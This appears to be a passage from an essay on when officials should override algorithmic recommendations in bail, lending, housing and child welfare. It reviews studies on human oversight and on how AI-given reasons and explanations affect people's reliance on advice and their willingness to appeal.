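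This is reassuring for someone like Ana, whose refusal might depend on which of several equally good models her lender happened to use. But so few applicants got in that even a small difference could matter. Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4% of those shown with the lower score. Given sampling error, showing the higher score could have raised this to about 5%, improving an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The result also doesn't show that the officers made better decisions than the models. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, and the models only predicted what officers had done in earlier years.

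Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Perhaps the cases that are difficult for the algorithm are also the ones where people don't know enough to notice a mistake. The hotline staff avoided this problem because they could look up the facts the tool had wrong.

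### Information, feedback, time and incentives

People who override a system successfully usually know something relevant that the system doesn't. But extra information can also mislead them, as it did the judges who worried about out-of-state addresses. It helps most when its meaning is clear, as with a record that contradicts the score or Ana's receipt for the debt she cleared. An impression of someone's character is much harder to weigh correctly, and the official may have based it on facts that the score already includes.

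Feedback could teach officials which of their impressions to trust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants did relatively well in a study where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies where they didn't. Bail judges may hear about a person they released who then committed a violent crime, but they never learn whether someone they detained would have behaved. A judge who learns only from mistaken releases will tend to become too strict.

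Courts could correct some of this by telling judges how all the people they released behaved, including the many who caused no trouble. They could also show each judge how often defendants with similar scores behaved well after other judges released them. Together, these measures would make a single shocking case less likely to dominate a judge's view of the risk, though neither would show what a particular detained person would have done.

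Officials need time to find the relevant fact and work out what it means. The hotline staff had time to look through the records. A bail judge with a short report and a five-minute hearing has little chance to find out whether a missing phone number means the defendant plans to disappear or just can't pay the bill. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure led people to rely too much on automated advice.

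Officials also respond to how a decision could affect them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates changed little. Judges who follow the recommendation can partly blame the algorithm if something goes wrong, and this seems to matter more to them during a campaign.

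The same motive can lead to lenient decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply reacting to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed how much blame judges risked. If someone commits a crime after being released, the judge is easier to blame for going against a recommendation than for following one.

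An institution that wants good overrides therefore has to protect people who make reasonable ones. If Ana's loan officer gets into trouble for every override that ends in a default, but never for refusing someone who would have repaid, the officer will learn not to override recommendations. The lender could instead judge an officer's overrides as a group. Suppose an officer lends to 50 people just below the lender's 60% threshold because of facts missing from their files, and 34 of them repay. Their repayment rate of 68% is above the threshold, so the overrides were good on the whole despite 16 defaults.

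### When overrides are scarce

Supervisors have limited time to approve overrides, and a housing service has a limited number of rooms. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official with a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of cases. In each case, the official sees how much good an override would do. An override used now may be unavailable for a later case where it would do more good.

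Suppose a housing caseworker has one override left and two families still to see. For each family, there is a 50% chance that an override would do no good, a 25% chance that it would do 12 units of good, and a 25% chance that it would do 28. On average it would do

0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 28 = 10.

She can therefore expect a gain of 10 if she saves the override for the second family. She should use it on the first family if it would do at least that much good, so a gain of either 12 or 28 is enough.

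With three families still to see, she should be more selective. If she saves the override after the first family, she will have one override for two families, which is the situation just described. Half the time she will use it on the next family, for a gain of 12 or 28. Otherwise she will keep it for the last one, which is worth 10 on average. The expected gain from saving it is

0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 28 + 0.5 × 10 = 15,

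so she should no longer spend it on a gain of 12.

In general, Pokharel and colleagues show that she should use an override when

gain ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1),

where *τ* is the number of cases left, including the present one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining cases. The right-hand side is what an extra override would be worth after the present case.

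How often she should use overrides depends on how the gains are spread out, not on their overall size. If every gain doubled, the threshold would double too, and she would make the same choices. But suppose an override would do no good half the time, 4 units of good 40% of the time and 84 units 10% of the time. The average is still 10, so with two families left she should still use the override on the first if the gain is at least 10, but this now happens one time in ten instead of half the time. When a few cases matter far more than the others, as when a room would get someone away from a violent partner, she should more often save the override for a later family.

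Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter when it would usually have gone to transitional housing were about 5% lower for each extra household that had left transitional housing in the past week. This fits with caseworkers giving out transitional housing more freely when rooms are free. Overrides were more common on Mondays, which staffing or a different mix of families could explain.

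The records are only weak evidence about how people override algorithms. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no official limit on overrides, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from the caseworkers' placements and counted departures from it. The researchers also couldn't see how much good each departure did. The model assumes that officials can judge this, but most of the bail judges apparently could not.

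A limit could still be useful when officials are unsure, because it would encourage them to save overrides for the cases where their evidence is best. But it should not apply to correcting mistakes. If Ana brings her receipt on the last day of the month, she has the same claim to a correction as someone who came on the first. An institution could limit overrides based on an official's general impression without limiting those that correct a demonstrable error.

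### Does oversight make flawed tools look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued that many governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable, because an agency can answer complaints by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

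*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised US immigration officers whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, even though it now made many more of them, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Human oversight therefore did little to counteract the change. Officers and supervisors may have approved of the new policy rather than overlooked a mistake. Even so, an agency that pointed to them as a safeguard for the people it detained would have been misleading the public.

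One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The hotline staff in Allegheny County reduced the harm from a fault nobody had planned for, whereas a fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find little sign that judges simply obey risk tools. Judges override them often, and in Virginia the effect of sentencing recommendations weakened over time. This is evidence against the view that officials approve whatever a tool recommends, but it is a weaker answer to Green, because the bail judges often overrode their algorithm and most of them made its decisions worse.

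It would also be a mistake to conclude that agencies should remove people and keep the tools. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight will work, and that the public should review the case before the agency can go ahead. This may ask more of algorithms than of officials, who often start work without any comparable test. But when an agency tells people that its staff will catch the tool's errors, it offers a safeguard that may not exist, which officials working without a tool don't do. It is therefore reasonable to ask how many errors the staff catch.

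The agency could find out by mixing test cases with known errors into its staff's ordinary work, and stopping any wrong decision before it reached a family. If staff caught 45 of 50 wrong scores but also rejected 200 of 1,000 correct ones, they would be overriding more than four correct scores for every wrong one. Whether this was worthwhile would depend on how serious each kind of mistake was. Merely requiring someone to approve each decision would not give the agency this information.

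### Mercy and fairness

A judge who overrides a tool may agree with its prediction but think that something else matters more. A study that measures only reoffending will count such an override as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

Bail in the mid-Atlantic city largely avoids this problem, because the law there requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a high-risk defendant out of pity would be ignoring that requirement. Accuracy is therefore a fair standard for those judges, although arrests measure crime imperfectly. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may look riskier than people elsewhere who behave the same way, and a judge who allows for this may look less accurate than she is.

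Sentencing is different, because judges may also consider how much a person is to blame. In Virginia, according to Lee and colleagues, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. Suppose a 19-year-old with a 40% risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old with a 30% risk have committed the same crime. A judge who spares only the younger one from prison should expect about ten more offences per 100 such pairs than if she spared only the older one. That is the worse choice if judged only on accuracy, but many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame for the same act, and someone who thinks so may reasonably accept some extra risk. The judge still needs accurate predictions to know how large that extra risk is.

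Some overrides are hard to classify. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article about Cheng and colleagues' study, quotes a hotline worker who set aside a prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker may have meant that old convictions don't predict harm to children, which researchers could check, or that people shouldn't have to answer for an old crime forever, even if it does slightly predict harm. Evidence about accuracy can't refute the second view, but a worker who holds it has to consider who bears the risk. Mercy towards a parent can endanger the child the worker is supposed to protect, whereas the people a judge's mercy can endanger are strangers.

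Officials may also show mercy to some people and not to others like them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia departed from the tool's advice in ways that favoured married or employed people and led to longer sentences for Black defendants. According to Lee and colleagues, judges in Kentucky were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A judge may feel merciful in each case and still treat Black defendants worse overall. But the bail judges who predicted misconduct better than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in whom they released, so fairness and accuracy don't always conflict.

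An institution can allow mercy and still check overrides for mistakes and unequal treatment. It could ask officials to record whether they are overriding a recommendation because they think it is mistaken or because something else matters more. It could test the first group of overrides for accuracy and check whether people in similar circumstances benefited equally from the second. Suppose Ana's file and score are both correct, but the loan officer wants to lend to her anyway because she needs the money to care for a sick parent. If she has a 58% chance of repaying, and a default costs the lender one and a half times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would lose on average 0.42 × 1.5 − 0.58 = 0.05, or a twentieth of what it earns on a repaid loan. The lender could afford such exceptions, and could let officers make them as long as they did so for every applicant with the same score and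 a similar need.

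## How reasons change what people do with a recommendation

A loan officer who can override a recommendation still has to decide when to do so. If the screen shows a reason for refusing Ana, the officer can check it against her file. But a reason might also make a bad recommendation more convincing, or the officer might not read it. Researchers have tested what people do with such reasons, and one of the largest experiments was about moral advice.

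### Advice about the stranger on the bridge

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked whether people follow moral advice more readily when it comes with an argument. They used a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone on a bridge could stop it by pushing a stranger onto the track, which would kill the stranger. Most people think pushing the stranger would be wrong.

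Participants read a question about sacrificing one person to save five, along with an answer from ChatGPT, and then gave their own judgement. In December 2022, ChatGPT had produced answers both for and against the sacrifice. The researchers divided participants into eight groups by varying whether the answer was for or against, whether it included several sentences of argument or only the advice, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". They registered their plan in advance and analysed responses from the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

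| Adviser | Argument? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

These effects are very large. Because the advice was assigned at random, the first row implies that at least 57 in every 100 people would have approved of pushing the stranger after one piece of advice but not after the other.

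The arguments made no detectable difference. Averaged over the two advisers, the advice shifted approval by 50 points when it included an argument and by 56.5 points when it didn't. Allowing for chance, the arguments could have added at most about three points to the effect of the advice. This is fairly good evidence that the arguments mattered little here, not just that the sample was too small to detect an effect.

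Participants noticed the arguments and found advice more plausible when it included one, but they were no more likely to follow it. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one. Ratings of the moral adviser's advice showed a similar difference.

### A way out of a dilemma?

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing, so they welcome any advice that gets them out of one and afterwards find a justification for having followed it. As evidence, they report that when the advice included an argument, people who followed ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than people who followed the moral adviser did (2.79 against 3.19), but rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). They infer that ChatGPT's followers made up for its lack of authority by persuading themselves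 that its advice was plausible.

This inference is doubtful. The researchers assigned advisers at random, but participants chose whether to follow them. If people are more demanding of a chatbot, those who follow its advice will tend to have found it especially plausible from the start. Among all participants, the difference in plausibility was much smaller (3.95 versus 3.76).

The experiment doesn't directly test whether people were looking for relief, because every participant received advice and every question was a dilemma. Its forerunner, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), provides a partial test. It also used a version in which a bystander can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Krügel and his colleagues considered this version more ambiguous, so if people follow advice because they find a question hard,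 advice should have had more influence there. Instead, it had more influence on judgements about pushing the stranger. However, pushing someone to their death may be more distressing to think about, so the result doesn't rule out the researchers' explanation.

There are also simpler explanations. Participants earned $1.25 for about five minutes' work, and some may have had no firm opinion and just followed the advice. The shortened advice also wasn't entirely without reasons, because the question already mentioned that one death would save five people, which is the main argument for pushing the stranger. *Justification optional*, the published version of the paper, is more cautious and suggests only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

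In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought other participants would have. Many must have been wrong about themselves, because the judgements participants said they would have made without the advice still differed according to the advice they had read. Unlike Howell's Gary, who knows that he is deferring to an app, a caseworker who sincerely says that she reached her own view after reading a recommendation may not know how much it influenced her.

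### Twelve strange answers

A smaller experiment found that reasons made a large difference. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) presented 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. A control group answered alone, and another group answered on a video call with six actors posing as participants. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system. The voice gave one group only its answers, and for the other it added a sentence or two of justification, such as that an option would save more lives. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that most people would find morally wrong.

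People who heard the AI's justifications conformed considerably more than people who heard only its answers. The difference was 0.8 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the first group would conform more than one from the second about 71% of the time. The justified answers had about as much influence as the six actors on the video call. But people on the call agreed aloud and then wrote down something else for 56% of their answers, compared with under 3% for people who heard the AI's justifications. This suggests that the people who agreed with the AI probably weren't just being polite.

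The experiment has only about 40 people in each group, and its measure of conformity is unclear. According to the paper, a low score shows high conformity and means that someone's answers were close to predictions based on the control group. But the researchers wrote the AI's answers to contradict the control group, so a low score should mean that a person resisted the AI's answers. The interviews still support the researchers' conclusion. People who heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as "a soulless machine" or say it needed more training, while people who heard justifications often credited it with knowledge of ethics.

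The two experiments' results may differ because one adviser gave a single answer and the other gave many strange ones. Someone who gets one surprising answer from a machine may wonder if it is right. After several, they will probably suspect that the machine is faulty, unless it gives reasons that make the answers seem principled. If this is right, reasons matter most to people who use a system every day, such as staff at a child-protection agency. Reasons could stop staff from dismissing a system that has detected something they missed, but could equally stop them from noticing that it has gone wrong.

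### Following right and wrong advice

Neither experiment could show whether reasons help people tell good advice from bad, because people disagree about the right answers to such dilemmas. Used-car prices allow a better test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had determined the right answers. All participants saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and half also saw an explanation of the advice. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

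People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For 1,000 recommendations, 750 right and 250 wrong, these rates would mean that people given explanations followed about 35 more of the right ones and rejected about six fewer of the wrong ones.

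Overall, the explanations improved accuracy by about three percentage points, apparently by making people agree with the system more often. Agreeing more often helps only if the system is usually right when people are inclined to override it, as it was here. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and the advice had been right in more than two-thirds of those cases. Someone who always followed the advice would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the most accurate group.

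That group saw explanations as well as separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's technical details. The researchers made the overall advice equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. People followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, but seeing them disagree made no difference. A lender that showed its officers separate verdicts on an applicant's income and credit history might likewise make refusals more persuasive without making mistakes easier to spot.

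These results are discouraging for Justifiable AI, which relies on readers to catch bad arguments. In the earlier example, Susan rejected nine out of ten bad arguments and still made more errors than if she had always followed the better system. The people pricing cars rejected fewer than four in ten wrong recommendations that came with explanations. A doctor reading about her own patient might do much better than these ordinary car buyers, but a hospital would need evidence of that.

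### Explanations that contained the mistake

An explanation should be most useful when people can see the recommendation's mistake in it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues showed 218 people the CVs of six applicants for an office job, each with a system's rating, and asked them to rate the applicants. The system's rating was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how each of five factors had affected the rating.

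When a rating was too low, the chart was wrong in the same way. One chart showed the applicant's final grade counting heavily against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade, so anyone who compared the two could see that something was wrong. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the ratings were accurate. People who saw the charts also said they better understood how the system worked.

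The researchers had expected the charts to help people notice errors, and found this opposite effect in an additional analysis they had not planned as a main test. The effect was fairly small, but it held when they took account of participants' experience as recruiters. Every wrong rating was too low, so the result may not hold for other kinds of error. With or without charts, people departed further from wrong ratings than from accurate ones, so they could often tell that something was wrong, but the charts seem to have made them less willing to act on it.

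Part of the reason may be that people don't study explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants spent little time on them, which surprised the researchers. People can also find explanations useful without using them well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether claims were true. They rated having explanations as more helpful than having none, but accepted wrong advice about equally often either way. One participant said the explanations sometimes made it possible to spot errors in the AI's logic. That may be true of this participant, but a lender shouldn't judge its explanations by asking officers whether they help.

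The wider evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the recommendation brought no further improvement on average. Explanations could still help in some settings and do harm in others. They also mention a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on wrong answers in particular, and research suggesting it matters whether people can verify a claim for themselves.

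This suggests giving the officer a reason they can check. An officer told only "high debts" may simply agree, but one given a link to the entry for an unpaid debt can compare it with Ana's receipt. The lender could also make officers record their own view before they see the recommendation. Mishra and colleagues report that measures that make it harder to accept advice without thinking reduce over-reliance but require more effort. This may be too much to ask of a bail judge with a five-minute hearing, but a lender could reserve it for applicants near the threshold.

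### When the decision goes against you

Reasons influence the people a decision is about as well as those who make it, and the American psychologist Tom Tyler has done much to explain how. His central finding is that people's willingness to accept a decision depends both on whether they won and on whether the authority heard their side, applied its rules neutrally, treated them with respect and seemed to have good motives.

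*Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026), a paper about explaining election results, argues that explanations are particularly important for people who get an outcome they didn't want. It cites a study suggesting that explaining an election result can make voters more satisfied with it, especially those who fared worse.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

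Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of how it reached its recommendation. People with explanations were still more inclined to appeal than not, but less strongly than people without them.

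The effect on trust is large, but participants had nothing at stake. A parent who has actually lost custody of a child may be less reassured by a paragraph about software. There is very little evidence about people in that position. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how people were affected when a UK justice body used AI to help handle their cases.

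The Dublin researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which fits Tyler's theory. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers measured feelings of respect but didn't vary them separately. People who already trusted the process may have been more likely to say they felt respected.

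Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people tend to see human judges as fairer than AI ones, more because they expect human judges to be accurate and thorough than because they expect them to listen. Making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the difference. So an explanation may reassure people partly by making them think the decision is probably correct, whether or not it is.

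### Fewer appeals, or fewer pointless ones?

A fall in appeals is good if the court was right, because people save money and avoid months of worry over cases they would have lost anyway. If the court was wrong, a fall means more people put up with an injustice. According to the press release on the Dublin study, the groups differed in the explanation they received, not in whether the ruling was correct, so the study can't show which kind of appeal the explanations discouraged.

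Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, and 100 of those rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of the people appeal, whether or not the ruling was right. With explanations, the number of appeals falls from 500 to 400. That could happen in very different ways:

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
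| Explanations discourage everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Explanations help people see who has a case | 60 | 340 | 400 |

In the second row, ten more people are left with a wrong ruling that nobody challenges, while in the third, ten more people challenge a wrong ruling, although the total number of appeals is the same. A court couldn't tell these results apart if it only counted appeals or only asked people how much they trusted it.

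The Dublin results give some reason to worry about the second. A general explanation of how an AI system works contains nothing about a person's own case, so it can't help them see whether the ruling was mistaken. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of how the AI had reached its recommendation. So at least some of the effect probably didn't depend on people learning anything that showed the ruling was right.

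But people affected by a recommendation have an advantage over the participants who priced cars or rated CVs, because they know about their own lives. If the lender's letter mentions the unpaid debt on Ana's file, she knows what to challenge. A letter describing only the lender's careful testing and respect for its customers would give her nothing to challenge and might persuade her to give up. Babic and colleagues reject justifications that serve only to keep people quiet, and such a letter could have that effect even if it were true and nobody intended it to.

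An institution could test which kind of letter better helps people challenge wrong decisions. It could randomly assign people to receive either a general account of the system or a list of the facts behind their decision, and tell everyone how to appeal. Independent reviewers would then examine a random sample of the decisions, including those that nobody appealed, and reverse any that were wrong. The better letter would be the one that led a larger share of the people with wrong decisions to appeal, even if it also led to more appeals overall.
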